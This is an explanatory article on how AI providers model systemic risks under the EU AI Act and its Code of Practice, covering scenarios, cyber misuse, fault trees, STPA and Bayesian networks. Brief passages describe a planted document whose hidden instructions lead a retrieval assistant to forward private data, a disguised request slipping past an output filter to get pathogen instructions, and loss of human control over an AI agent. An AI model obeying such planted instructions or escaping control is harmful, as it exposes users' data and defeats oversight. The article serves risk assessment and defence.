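# Systemic risk modelling for general-purpose AI: building, judging and validating risk models

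## What systemic risk modelling is and what the rules ask for

Systemic risk modelling means tracing, step by step, how an advanced AI model could lead to large-scale harm and, where the evidence allows, estimating how likely and severe that harm would be. The name comes from European rules. The EU AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and place them on the European market ("providers") to assess and reduce those models' systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way of doing so. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The techniques are older than the name, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace them to nuclear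 and aerospace engineering, in particular to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale attempt to break a catastrophic failure into smaller events and put a probability on each.

Before a release, AI companies mostly measure capability. They run evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do, and tie their safeguards to the results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation SaferAI, objects that capability is only the source of a risk. If evaluators find that an AI model solves 70% of a set of hacking exercises, they still don't know how many criminals would use it, whom those criminals would attack, how often the attacks would succeed or how much damage they would do. A risk model is meant to estimate these things.

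### The basic concepts in one example

Take ransomware: a criminal group breaks into a company's network, locks its files and demands money for the key. All the figures here are invented. Fifty groups each make 20 attempts a year. An attempt has three steps. The group gets a foothold with a deceptive email (which works 20% of the time), spreads through the network (50%) and locks enough files to do real damage (40%). A successful attack costs the victim €2 million on average. The expected harm per year is then

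$$N \times a \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3) \times D = 50 \times 20 \times 0.04 \times €2\text{m} = €80\text{m}$$

where $N$ is the number of groups, $a$ the attempts per group, $D$ the damage per success, and each $p$ the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did.

That €80 million is the baseline, the level of harm without the AI model. The groups then get an AI model that writes better emails. This capability is the hazard, and the scenario describes who uses it, against whom and by which steps. The chance of a foothold rises from 20% to 30%, and because the emails take less work, each group makes 30 attempts instead of 20. Expected harm rises to €180 million, and the €100 million increase is the uplift.

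Either change alone would have added €40 million, but together they add more than €80 million. Murray and colleagues give this as one reason to build risk models, because a capability that looks tolerable by itself may not be tolerable in combination with another. The example also shows why a test score is a poor substitute for a risk estimate. If the old emails had already worked 95% of the time, even a perfect email-writing AI model could have raised the success rate of attacks by only about 5%.

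The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. An average yearly loss doesn't show whether harm is frequent and small or rare and severe. Forty ordinary ransomware attacks a year, at €2 million each, cause the same average yearly loss (€80 million) as one €800 million attack on a power grid every ten years, but a regulator might well treat the two cases differently.

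### The Code's sequence, from identification to acceptance

The Code's Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has ten commitments, each with numbered measures. A company that signs it must complete the whole assessment at least once before placing an AI model on the market, and again if later events undermine the result.

The assessment starts with identification (Measure 2.1). The provider compiles a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, looks at the nature and sources of each, and keeps the systemic ones. A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced AI models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale across the value chain. Four "specified" risks go on the list whatever this search turns up:

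- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the AI model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by lowering the barriers for people who could not otherwise have made or used such weapons.
- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the AI model.
- **Cyber offence:** the AI model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
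- **Harmful manipulation:** the AI model enables the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that the Commission has since named threats to fundamental rights alongside these four. Under the Code, providers must look for risks to fundamental rights in the open search, but none is already on the list.

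The provider then writes scenarios for every risk on the list (Measure 2.2). The Code requires their number and level of detail to be "appropriate" but gives no figure.

The analysis comes next. It consists of five measures, which may overlap and repeat. Under Measure 3.1, the provider gathers model-independent information, such as incident records, published research, forecasts, and interviews with experts or with the people a harm would affect. In the ransomware example, this information would supply the number of criminal groups and the average loss, and so most of the baseline. Under Measure 3.2, the provider evaluates the AI model itself. The methods include benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour) and human uplift studies, which compare people who have the AI model's help with people who do not. Some of the testing must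 be open-ended, to catch behaviour nobody thought to test for.

Measure 3.3 is the duty to model the risk. It has three requirements:

1. The provider uses risk modelling methods that are at least state of the art.
2. The work builds on the scenarios from Measure 2.2.
3. It takes into account at least the information from the identification stage and from the rest of the analysis, evaluation results included.

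The third requirement rules out a common shortcut, in which one team draws up threat scenarios, another runs benchmarks and nobody connects the two.

Measure 3.4 requires the provider to estimate the probability and severity of harm. Monitoring after release (Measure 3.5) adds evidence that laboratory tests cannot provide, from user feedback, incident reports and signs of misuse. The provider must also give independent external evaluators free access to the AI model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the AI model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

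Finally, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable (Measure 4.1), and may go ahead only if it is. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in the assessment, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail. Tier definitions may include risk estimates but need not, so the decision can rest on a capability threshold even though the provider must take its risk modelling into account. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose for themselves how much risk to accept. They must set the criteria beforehand, however, which makes it harder to change them just before a release.

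The provider's report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI, must describe the results of the risk modelling and justify the estimates. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the AI model's full capabilities.

### Modelling and estimation are separate duties

The glossary in the Future of Life Institute copy defines systemic risk modelling as a structured process for "specifying pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". People often call this "threat modelling", but the drafters avoided that term because it has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity. In the ransomware case, modelling means setting out the path from email to foothold to locked files, and what has to be true at each point. The definition doesn't include putting a number on the outcome, which is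 estimation.

The Code accepts qualitative estimates, such as a score of "moderate" or "critical" or a matrix entry combining "unlikely" with "high impact", as well as ranges in percentages and euros. A provider can therefore complete both measures without stating a probability. But a provider that gives a damage figure without explaining how the damage would come about has skipped Measure 3.3. Whatever the format, the methods behind an estimate must be at least state of the art, which the glossary defines only in general terms. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which methods would qualify.

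Murray and colleagues argue for numbers because people can check them. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damages and yearly losses stay flat, the modellers know the model needs fixing, whereas a forecast that damages will rise "significantly" is consistent with almost any outcome. This seems right, but the check needs data on harm that AI has caused, and they concede that there is very little of it. Many of the numbers will therefore go untested for now, and readers can easily mistake a precise figure for a well-supported one.

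Researchers, including Murray and colleagues, generally use "risk modelling" for both the scenarios and the numbers, while in the Code it covers only the pathways. A risk model in the broad sense is a structured account of how a hazard leads to harm, with or without numbers.

### What is binding, and on whom

The Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are legally binding. Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of AI models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The law presumes that an AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations).

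Signing the Code is the easier way to show compliance, since the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta has not signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Non-signatories must satisfy the Act by other means, but the Code still informs the Commission's view of those means, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*.

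The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For AI models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts on 2 August 2027 (Portugal Global, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The Commission can demand documents, evaluate AI models itself, order corrections and restrict access to the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

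The Commission used these powers within the month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and reports that providers of AI models with systemic risk were asked extra questions on Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and lists the subjects of the safety requests as model safety, security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. The list does not name risk modelling, but the Commission may ask for any documentation it needs to check compliance with Article 55.

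It is hard to predict how strictly the AI Office will judge a risk model. GovAI finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and that their results are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The AI Office is buying in expertise. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that a consortium led by the consulting firm Capgemini will model cyber offence risks for the office and develop evaluation tools.

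California's SB 53, a state law on developers of frontier AI models, raises the same difficulty. According to Jackson and colleagues, SB 53, the EU AI Act and the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for developers to assess systemic risks but largely leave the method open. The EU's Code stands out in their account because it specifically calls for both modelling and estimation, but neither the EU nor California prescribes a technique.

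### Capability thresholds and safety cases

Two other tools turn up in the same documents as risk models, and readers easily confuse them.

Under a capability threshold, a company adds certain safeguards once an AI model reaches a measured level of ability. A risk threshold would set a limit on harm itself. Murray and colleagues give an example from American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,155 years of continuous flying. Capability thresholds are much easier to apply, since a company can test for a capability before anyone comes to harm, but they lack a reason for setting the threshold at one level rather than another. A risk model can supply that reason if it supports a claim of the form "an AI model that scores above X on this benchmark would lead to expected damages above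 Y".

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given context. It starts from that conclusion and works down to the claims that the conclusion depends on. A risk model follows events in order, from hazard to harm. It doesn't start from the conclusion that the system is safe, and may well show that the risk is too high. In a safety case, a risk model can serve as evidence that the developer has found and estimated the main hazards.

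Both are harder to be confident in when they have many parts. If a safety case rests on ten independent claims and its author is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%. Murray and colleagues accept that the problem partly applies to their own method, but believe they can still make confident overall claims by giving every parameter a range and carrying the ranges through the calculation.

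### The order of work in six steps

Murray and colleagues' method is a useful guide to the order of the work. They developed it on cyber attacks and intend it for all four specified risks, but they make no claim about diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. The first two steps roughly match Measures 2.2 and 3.3 of the Code, and the other four are a quantitative way to meet Measure 3.4.

1. **Define the scenarios.** Choose a representative set of combinations of attacker, target and method of attack.
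2. **Construct a risk model for each scenario.** Its parameters are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage per successful attack.
3. **Quantify the baseline.** Estimate those parameters for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. **Choose key risk indicators.** Pick measurable evidence, such as benchmark scores, that bears on the parameters.
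5. **Estimate the uplift.** Ask experts how a given result on an indicator would change each parameter.
6. **Combine the estimates.** Draw values at random from the experts' ranges, compute the harm, and repeat this many times to obtain a distribution of the total risk.

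## From identified risks to a set of scenarios

Risk identification gives a provider a list of entries such as "cyber offence", which are too broad for anyone to estimate their probability. Appendix 1 of the Code can help narrow them down. Besides types of risk, it lists sources of systemic risk: capabilities (what an AI model can do, such as planning over long periods), propensities (what it tends to do, such as deceiving users) and affordances (what its surroundings let it do, such as running tools without supervision). It also lists contextual factors, including the number of users and the number and motives of possible attackers. In the ransomware example, the skill of writing convincing emails is a capability, a readiness to write them for criminals is a propensity, access to an email account is an affordance, and the fifty criminal groups are context. A scenario combines these into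 an account of who does what to whom.

### A vague risk made precise

Consider the statement "the AI model could help attackers disrupt critical infrastructure". One expert might picture a hobbyist who takes a utility's website offline, another a state that cuts the power to half a country. If one says 90% and the other 1%, they may not disagree about anything. A version that both could estimate might look like this, with invented details:

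| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Actor | Groups with the skills of a capable state agency and unrestricted access to the AI model |
| Target | Small water utilities in the EU |
| Steps | Enter the office network, cross into the systems that run the plant, interrupt the water supply for at least 24 hours |
| Harm | Costs to the utility and its customers, in euros |
| Time frame | Attacks that begin within 12 months of the AI model's release |
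| Comparison case | The same groups, targets and period, without the AI model |

These entries correspond to the terms in the ransomware calculation. The actor and the time frame determine how many groups and attempts to count, each step needs a success probability, and the harm entry defines the damage per success. The 24-hour minimum specifies which incidents qualify, so that two experts, or someone who later checks the estimate against real incidents, will count the same events.

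But a more precise scenario covers fewer cases. This one now excludes an insider who sabotages the pumps by hand and an attack on a large utility, and someone has to decide whether either needs its own scenario.

### Combining actors, targets and attack routes

The first step in Murray and colleagues' method is to choose combinations of actor, target and vector (type of attack). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, applies this to cyber attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues also considered the attacker's intent and the target's level of defence, but dropped both as separate dimensions because intent follows from the actor and the vector, and the level of defence follows from the target.

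They used existing lists where possible so that others could repeat the exercise. For actors, they took the research organisation RAND's five-level scale of "operational capacity", which runs from amateur hacking (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). For targets, they took the American and British governments' lists of critical infrastructure sectors. For vectors, they began with seven attack types that Rodriguez and colleagues had compiled in 2025 from incident data at Google and the security firm Mandiant.

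Lists like these yield 560 combinations, by the count in Murray and colleagues' methodology paper. A single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so nobody is going to model them all. The team merged the sectors into four groups with similar weak points, attackers and consequences. With cybersecurity experts, they also redefined the attack types, since some described only one step of an attack: phishing, for instance, is usually a way in, and the damage comes later. They then paired actors with targets, added vectors, and applied four rules:

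- Favour scenarios that have been common in the past.
- Remove unrealistic ones. Hobbyists generally can't attack critical infrastructure.
- Keep only those where AI should make a non-negligible difference to the success rate, the number of attacks or the kind of target within reach.
- Remove near-duplicates.

Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the list over several rounds, and nine scenarios remained:

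| | Scenario | Actor | Target | Attack route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing | OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Social engineering, fraud by business email |
| 2 | Data breach | OC2 | As above | Purchased login details, data theft, extortion |
| 3 | Access brokering (breaking in and selling the access) | OC2 | As above | Phishing, software that steals credentials |
| 4 | Denial of service | OC3 | As above | Flooding systems with traffic |
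| 5 | Ransomware, small firms | OC3 | As above, small enterprises | Flaw in a public-facing application, double extortion |
| 6 | Ransomware, large firms | OC3 | As above, large enterprises | As in scenario 5 |
| 7 | Sabotage, small facilities | OC4 | Critical infrastructure | From office network to control systems |
| 8 | Sabotage, large facilities | OC4 | Critical infrastructure | As in scenario 7 |
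| 9 | Espionage | OC5 | Government, defence, communications | Malware that changes its form, data theft |

The two ransomware scenarios differ only in the size of the victim, and so do the two sabotage scenarios. The team wanted to see whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger and better-defended targets. In all nine scenarios, the team measures harm in US dollars, although an attack on infrastructure can also kill people.

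The procedure has the advantage of being easy to follow and to dispute. But the rule about expected uplift requires modellers to guess, before any modelling, the quantity that the risk model is supposed to estimate. If they wrongly think AI is useless for an attack, they will drop the scenario, and no later step will correct the mistake.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the preference for historical cases is a weakness. Experts suggested to them that AI might lead to entirely new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a self-spreading AI program. They respond that novel scenarios probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This is plausible for ordinary losses from cyber crime, but much less reassuring for systemic risk, where one unprecedented event could outweigh many years of ordinary losses.

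The method also presupposes an attacker, and so it fits misuse better than accidents or damage that builds up slowly across society.

### Starting from the properties of the AI system

To find hazards of those other kinds, an assessor can start from the AI system itself. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for this, developed at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. The framework adapts probabilistic risk assessment, the engineering approach used in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Because AI systems don't divide neatly into components with known failure rates, the framework divides them into "aspects" instead.

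The taxonomy sorts aspects into four categories: capabilities, affordances, domain knowledge and impact domains. Capabilities and affordances mean roughly what they mean in the Code. Domain knowledge includes expertise in fields such as biology or computer security, and impact domains are where harm occurs, namely individuals, society and the biosphere. Below these categories are four more levels, down to individual hazards. The hazards listed are only examples, and assessors must add ones that suit their own system, using incident databases, expert interviews and catalogues from other fields. For instance, an assessor could take the phishing entry in a catalogue of hacking techniques and derive an AI-specific hazard, such as deceptive messages that exploit knowledge of the recipient's psychology.

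The assessor then examines the aspects in several ways. In bottleneck analysis, the assessor raises one aspect to the highest level plausible for the system, holds everything else fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. This can show, for example, how much planning ability an AI system would need before it could carry out strategic deception. The assessor separately checks both competence and incompetence, because an AI system can cause harm by doing something dangerous well or by doing something useful badly. It can also do both at once, as when it skilfully executes a plan whose side effects it doesn't understand.

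Interaction analysis checks pairs of aspects, such as hacking knowledge and privileged access to a network, for combined effects like the one in the ransomware example. Because 50 aspects would form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend going through known and newly imagined threats for the larger groups rather than trying to list them all.

All of this produces hazards, which the assessor still has to connect to harm. A pathway in the framework has six elements, and Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate them with an AI assistant that draws on a store of documents:

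1. The source aspect is the assistant's ability to add outside documents to its store.
2. The hazard next to that source is that an attacker could plant a document with hidden instructions.
3. In the intermediate step, the assistant processes the document and stores it.
4. The propagation mechanism is retrieval: a later, innocent query brings the instructions back up, and the assistant acts on them.
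5. The hazard next to the endpoint is that the assistant forwards private data to an outsider.
6. The terminal aspect, where the harm occurs, is individuals' privacy and security.

Assessors trace pathways in both directions. Forward chaining starts with a capability, such as advanced reasoning, and follows it through the exploitation of a software flaw to the failure of a power grid. Backward chaining starts with a harm, such as mass manipulation, and works back to what it would require. Mass manipulation would require a detailed model of human psychology, which would in turn require strong reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. Event trees and fault trees are standard diagrams for forward and backward chaining respectively. Working backward can also reveal causes that the forward search missed.

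Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question". Murray and colleagues call the result systematic but potentially overwhelming, which seems fair. The framework is good at generating candidates, but a team using it would still need rules like those in the cyber work to decide which ones to model in detail.

### Imagining events without precedent

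Both methods rely on categories that somebody has already thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible catastrophes into the observed, the imagined but not yet observed, and the unimagined, and propose a routine for moving events from the third group to the second. They worry about what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

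They borrow the routine from American terrorism insurance. Under a federal programme, insurers have to estimate their losses from attacks that never took place. One request described a radiological bomb in Atlanta, down to the street corner, the hour and the wind, and asked for the likely cost of property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI, repeatedly:

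1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes a detailed narrative of one catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, whose job is to assess risks for insurers, estimate how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost.
3. In the meantime, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the two sets of estimates.
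5. It publishes the narrative and the revised figures.
6. It writes a new narrative, and the cycle starts again.

For sudden, catastrophic losses, the combined estimate of expected annual harm is

$$\hat R = \hat\lambda_O\,\hat\xi_O + \hat\lambda_I\,\hat\xi_I$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of events per year, $\xi$ the average loss per event, $O$ stands for observed and $I$ for imagined. Now take an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically and notices only a share $\pi$ of the imagined risk. Compared with this estimate, the analyst's figure is too low by $(1-\pi)\,\hat\lambda_I\,\hat\xi_I$. Suppose the imagined events would happen once in 50 years and cost €10 billion each, or €200 million a year on average. An analyst who notices a quarter of that risk misses €150 million a year.

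This result is weaker than it looks because it measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, which may itself be wrong. Carpenter and colleagues add random error to the underwriters' loss figures, but they assume that this error averages to zero, and nobody can check that assumption for an event that has never happened.

They also consider the opposite danger, that a frightening story leads to inflated estimates and a needless ban. They propose separating the storytellers from the underwriters, so that the underwriters can assign a very low frequency to a lurid story. This works only if underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme. If both groups share the same fears, separating them will not help much.

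Insurance practice also supports the proposal better for estimating the cost of a catastrophe than for estimating its frequency. The terrorism exercise mainly estimates what an attack would cost if it happened, and it provides no comparable precedent for estimating how often an AI catastrophe would occur. Vivid detail makes frequency harder to estimate, because a bomb on one particular corner at one particular minute has a probability close to zero. A useful frequency has to refer to the whole class of events that the story represents, and Carpenter and colleagues do not say which details an estimator needs.

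Detailed narratives are more immediately useful for showing where someone could have intervened. Carpenter and colleagues ask for stories with at least one pivotal step at which a different action would have prevented the loss. A provider can learn from such a step even if it doesn't trust the probability. The case for the whole routine remains theoretical, and those who proposed it say the best way to find out whether it has any value is to run it.

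### Incomplete coverage

Whichever method a provider uses, it ends up modelling a fraction of what could go wrong. The full risk is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{modelled}} + R_{\text{imagined but not modelled}} + R_{\text{unimagined}}$$

Since harm can't be negative, the sum over the chosen scenarios is a lower bound on the total. If that sum exceeds what a provider has declared acceptable, the risk is too high and the provider can stop the calculation there. If the sum is below the limit, the total may still exceed it, because the other two terms may be large. The safety margin that the Code requires has to cover those terms as well as ordinary errors, and the Code gives no figure for it.

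Murray and colleagues wanted a single number for total risk to compare with a risk tolerance. They found that experts could give credible estimates only for highly detailed scenarios, so they sacrificed breadth. Their estimates for individual scenarios are probably too low as well, because for simplicity they set to zero the "leak" term, which accounts for routes to success that the risk model leaves out. They also warn that their method likely underestimates risks where rare, extreme losses dominate.

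The lower bound holds only if the scenarios do not overlap and the estimates are not too high. Experts who have just read a gripping scenario may well overestimate it.

Even when both conditions hold, the bound applies to total harm, not to uplift. AI may help defenders in some scenarios that nobody modelled, so the sum could overstate the net increase in harm. Percentage uplift is even less reliable, because the cyber team kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to matter. Suppose that the chosen scenarios cause €100 million of harm a year, that AI raises this to €150 million, and that all other cyber crime costs €900 million and doesn't change. Uplift is then 50% in the chosen scenarios but 5% overall.

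Several methods can test coverage, but none measures how much nobody has imagined. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend comparing forward and backward chaining. Modellers can also compare the list with incident databases and hazard catalogues, and ask outside experts what is missing, which is how the suggestion about self-driving cars arose.

A list built from combinations can also be checked for gaps, because every empty cell should have a recorded reason. In the cyber list, six of the nine scenarios involve organisations with money or valuable data, and none involves the fourth target group, transport and emergency services. There may be a good reason for this omission, but a provider that adopted the list would need to know it.

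A provider could also bring in a new team to write scenarios. If the team keeps finding serious scenarios that the existing list doesn't cover, coverage is poor. If it stops finding them, that is only mildly reassuring, because the new team may share the old team's blind spots. Carpenter and colleagues add that speculation can itself cause overconfidence, because people who have imagined many disasters may underestimate what they have not imagined. The most severe test of coverage is an incident that no scenario described, but by then it is too late to prevent it.

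### Overlapping scenarios

Overlap between scenarios, by contrast, makes the sum too high because shared harm is counted twice. Suppose one scenario covers ransomware against hospitals, with €60 million of expected harm a year, and another covers AI-written phishing against the health sector, with €50 million. If €20 million comes from ransomware attacks on hospitals that began with an AI-written phishing email, both scenarios include it, and their combined harm is €90 million rather than €110 million. With enough overlap, the sum across all scenarios can exceed the true total, so it is no longer a lower bound.

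Adding up the nine cyber scenarios could create this problem. The access brokers in scenario 3 sell the kind of access that the criminals in scenario 2 buy. If the damage in scenario 3 includes what the buyers do, the total counts some losses twice. The two ransomware scenarios may also involve the same criminal groups, and a group that attacks large firms has less time to attack small ones. Adding those two results is valid only if each estimate accounts for how the groups divide their attempts between large and small firms.

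Carpenter and colleagues therefore require categories that don't overlap before anyone adds them up. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let theirs overlap, because real risks cross boundaries and strict categories would hide the connections. Each approach suits a different stage. Overlap does little harm during the search, when missing a hazard is worse than finding it twice. Before adding anything up, the modellers need a rule that assigns each loss to exactly one scenario, for instance by the actor who finally causes the damage. Under that rule, harm done with purchased access would belong to the buyer's scenario, and the broker's would include only losses that the broker causes directly.

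## Choosing the structure of the risk model

A scenario names the events that lead to harm, but modellers must also decide how those events relate. In the ransomware example, multiplying 20%, 50% and 40% assumed that the three steps happen in that order, that an attack needs all of them and that there is no other route. Assumptions like these make up the risk model's structure. In their workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues warn that these choices are hard to revisit later, and they find no consensus on which structure suits which AI risk. If two teams model the same scenario with different structures, their results are hard to compare.

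Choosing a structure is easier once the provider has decided what question it needs to answer. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), another paper from SaferAI, compares the main candidate structures from safety engineering and gives an AI example for each.

### Event trees and event chains

An event tree starts from one initiating event and branches forward, usually at yes-or-no points. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a company releases an AI model that can run convincing phishing schemes. Do attackers adapt it? If so, do existing defences detect the attack? If not, does the attack compromise critical infrastructure? Each path through the tree ends in a different outcome, from minor disruption to widespread power failure.

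The ransomware calculation used a single average loss of €2 million, which a tree can break down. Suppose 60% of victims have working backups and lose €0.5 million each, while the rest lose €4.25 million each. The average is still €2 million, but of the 40 successful attacks a year, the 16 on victims without backups account for €68 million of the €80 million in damage. If the share with backups rose to 80%, expected harm would fall to €50 million, even if the attackers' success rate stayed the same.

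An event chain is an event tree in which only one path leads to harm, and a failure at any step ends the attempt. The ransomware calculation and the risk models in Murray and colleagues' method both have this structure. In the companion study of cyber attacks, Barrett, Murray and colleagues take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Modellers of biological, manipulation or loss-of-control risks have no equivalent catalogue, according to the workshop paper, so they must define and defend their own steps.

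Trees and chains need a probability for each branch, given everything that happened before it. They are a poor fit for attacks that partly succeed, or for attackers who fail at one step, go back and try something else. Trees also grow quickly, because ten yes-or-no points can produce 1,024 outcomes.

### Fault trees

In a fault tree, the analyst starts with the harm and works back to the combinations of causes that would produce it. Causes joined by an AND gate must all occur, while any one of the causes joined by an OR gate is enough.

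Suppose an attacker can shut down a water plant only by entering the office network (A) and then crossing into the control systems, either with a stolen operator login (B) or through a flaw in the remote-access software (C). The harm needs A and (B or C). Let the probabilities be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and assume that the events are independent. The chance that at least one crossing works is one minus the chance that both fail, so

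$$P(\text{harm}) = 0.1 \times (1 - 0.8 \times 0.7) = 0.1 \times 0.44 = 0.044$$

Adding B and C instead would have given 0.05, because it counts cases in which both crossings work twice.

In this tree, the smallest combinations of causes sufficient for the harm, called "minimal cut sets", are A with B and A with C. Since A belongs to both, halving its probability halves the risk, to 0.022. Halving the probability of C reduces the risk only to 0.032, though removing C altogether would reduce it to 0.02. A defender can use such comparisons to decide what to fix. Touzet and colleagues also recommend using cut sets to decide which pathways to quantify first.

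Independence is doubtful when one AI model helps with every step. If every attacker who managed A were certain to manage B or C as well, the risk would be 0.1, more than twice the calculated figure.

The gates in a fault tree also require events that either happen or don't. This works for a stolen login, but much less well for social harms. Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its branches include convincing fakes, failed detection, targeted delivery and amplification by recommendation algorithms. All of these come in degrees, and nobody knows how much of each an election can withstand.

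Engineers often join the two kinds of tree in a "bow-tie" diagram, with a critical event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Touzet and colleagues put the loss of human control over an AI agent in the middle. Barriers on the left, such as red-teaming and limits on computing power, are meant to prevent it, and those on the right, such as shutdown protocols, are meant to limit the damage. The diagram makes it easy to see when a provider has many preventive barriers but no plan for limiting the damage if they fail.

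### FAIR: frequency, vulnerability and loss

Companies that want to express cyber risk in money often use Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). Its basic calculation is

$$\text{expected annual loss} = \text{threat events per year} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{loss per event}$$

"Vulnerability" here means the chance that an attempt causes a loss, not a flaw in software. In the ransomware example, 1,000 attempts a year, a vulnerability of 4% and a loss of €2 million per successful attempt give the same €80 million. An analyst would normally enter a range for each of the three and combine them by Monte Carlo simulation, the repeated random sampling used in the last of Murray and colleagues' six steps.

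FAIR suits a firm deciding how much to spend on security or insurance, but it leaves out too much detail for an AI provider. Multiplying the success rates of the separate steps showed that better emails raised the overall success rate from 4% to 6%. With only FAIR's single vulnerability figure, an expert would have to guess that 6% directly. *Open Problems* likewise criticises FAIR for lacking the causal structure to show how a particular AI capability enables a particular attack.

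Touzet and colleagues add that users of FAIR often assume that factors are independent and that extreme losses are very rare or impossible. These assumptions keep the calculation manageable but can understate the largest losses and attacks that hit many organisations at once, which matter most for systemic risk. They come from how people apply FAIR, and researchers have combined it with Bayesian networks to relax them.

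### STPA: unsafe interactions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) deals with accidents in which every component works as designed. The analyst maps who or what controls the system, which actions each controller can take and what feedback it receives, rather than listing component failures. The analyst then looks for circumstances in which it would be unsafe for a controller to take an action, fail to take it, take it at the wrong moment or stop it too soon.

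Touzet and colleagues apply this to the release of an AI model. An automated policy engine checks the model's outputs, and a human team monitors its use. A malicious user disguises a request for a laboratory protocol, the engine lets the answer through, and the team intervenes only after the user has instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. A fault tree could include "the engine fails" and "the team fails", but the engine may have applied its rules correctly and the team may have met its required response time. The danger is that this response time is too long for the kind of mistake the engine makes.

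STPA therefore suits questions about oversight, including many loss-of-control scenarios, and it needs a description of the organisation as much as one of the AI model. But it produces no probabilities, and a thorough analysis can identify more unsafe actions than anyone can fix, without ranking them by importance. Under the Code, a provider could use STPA to specify pathways for Measure 3.3 but would still need another method to estimate the risk.

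### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents each variable as a node with a set of possible states. Arrows run from a variable to those it influences, and each node has a table giving the probability of its states for every combination of its "parents", the nodes whose arrows point to it. Take a network with two parents and one outcome, again with invented figures:

| Attackers have an AI model that writes convincing emails | Company has an upgraded filter | Chance that an employee opens a malicious email |
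|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 30% |
| Yes | Yes | 10% |
| No | No | 20% |
| No | Yes | 5% |

Suppose attackers have the AI model with probability 60% and, independently, half of companies have the filter. Weighting the four rows by these probabilities gives an overall chance of 17%. If it becomes certain that attackers have the AI model, the figure rises to 20%. If every company then upgrades its filter, it falls to 10%.

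Modellers can use the same network to reason from effects back to causes. If they learn that an employee opened a malicious email, the probability that the company lacked the new filter rises from 50% to 76%. This kind of diagnosis is difficult with a simple chain. Modellers can also enter a new evaluation result at one node and update the probabilities elsewhere in the network.

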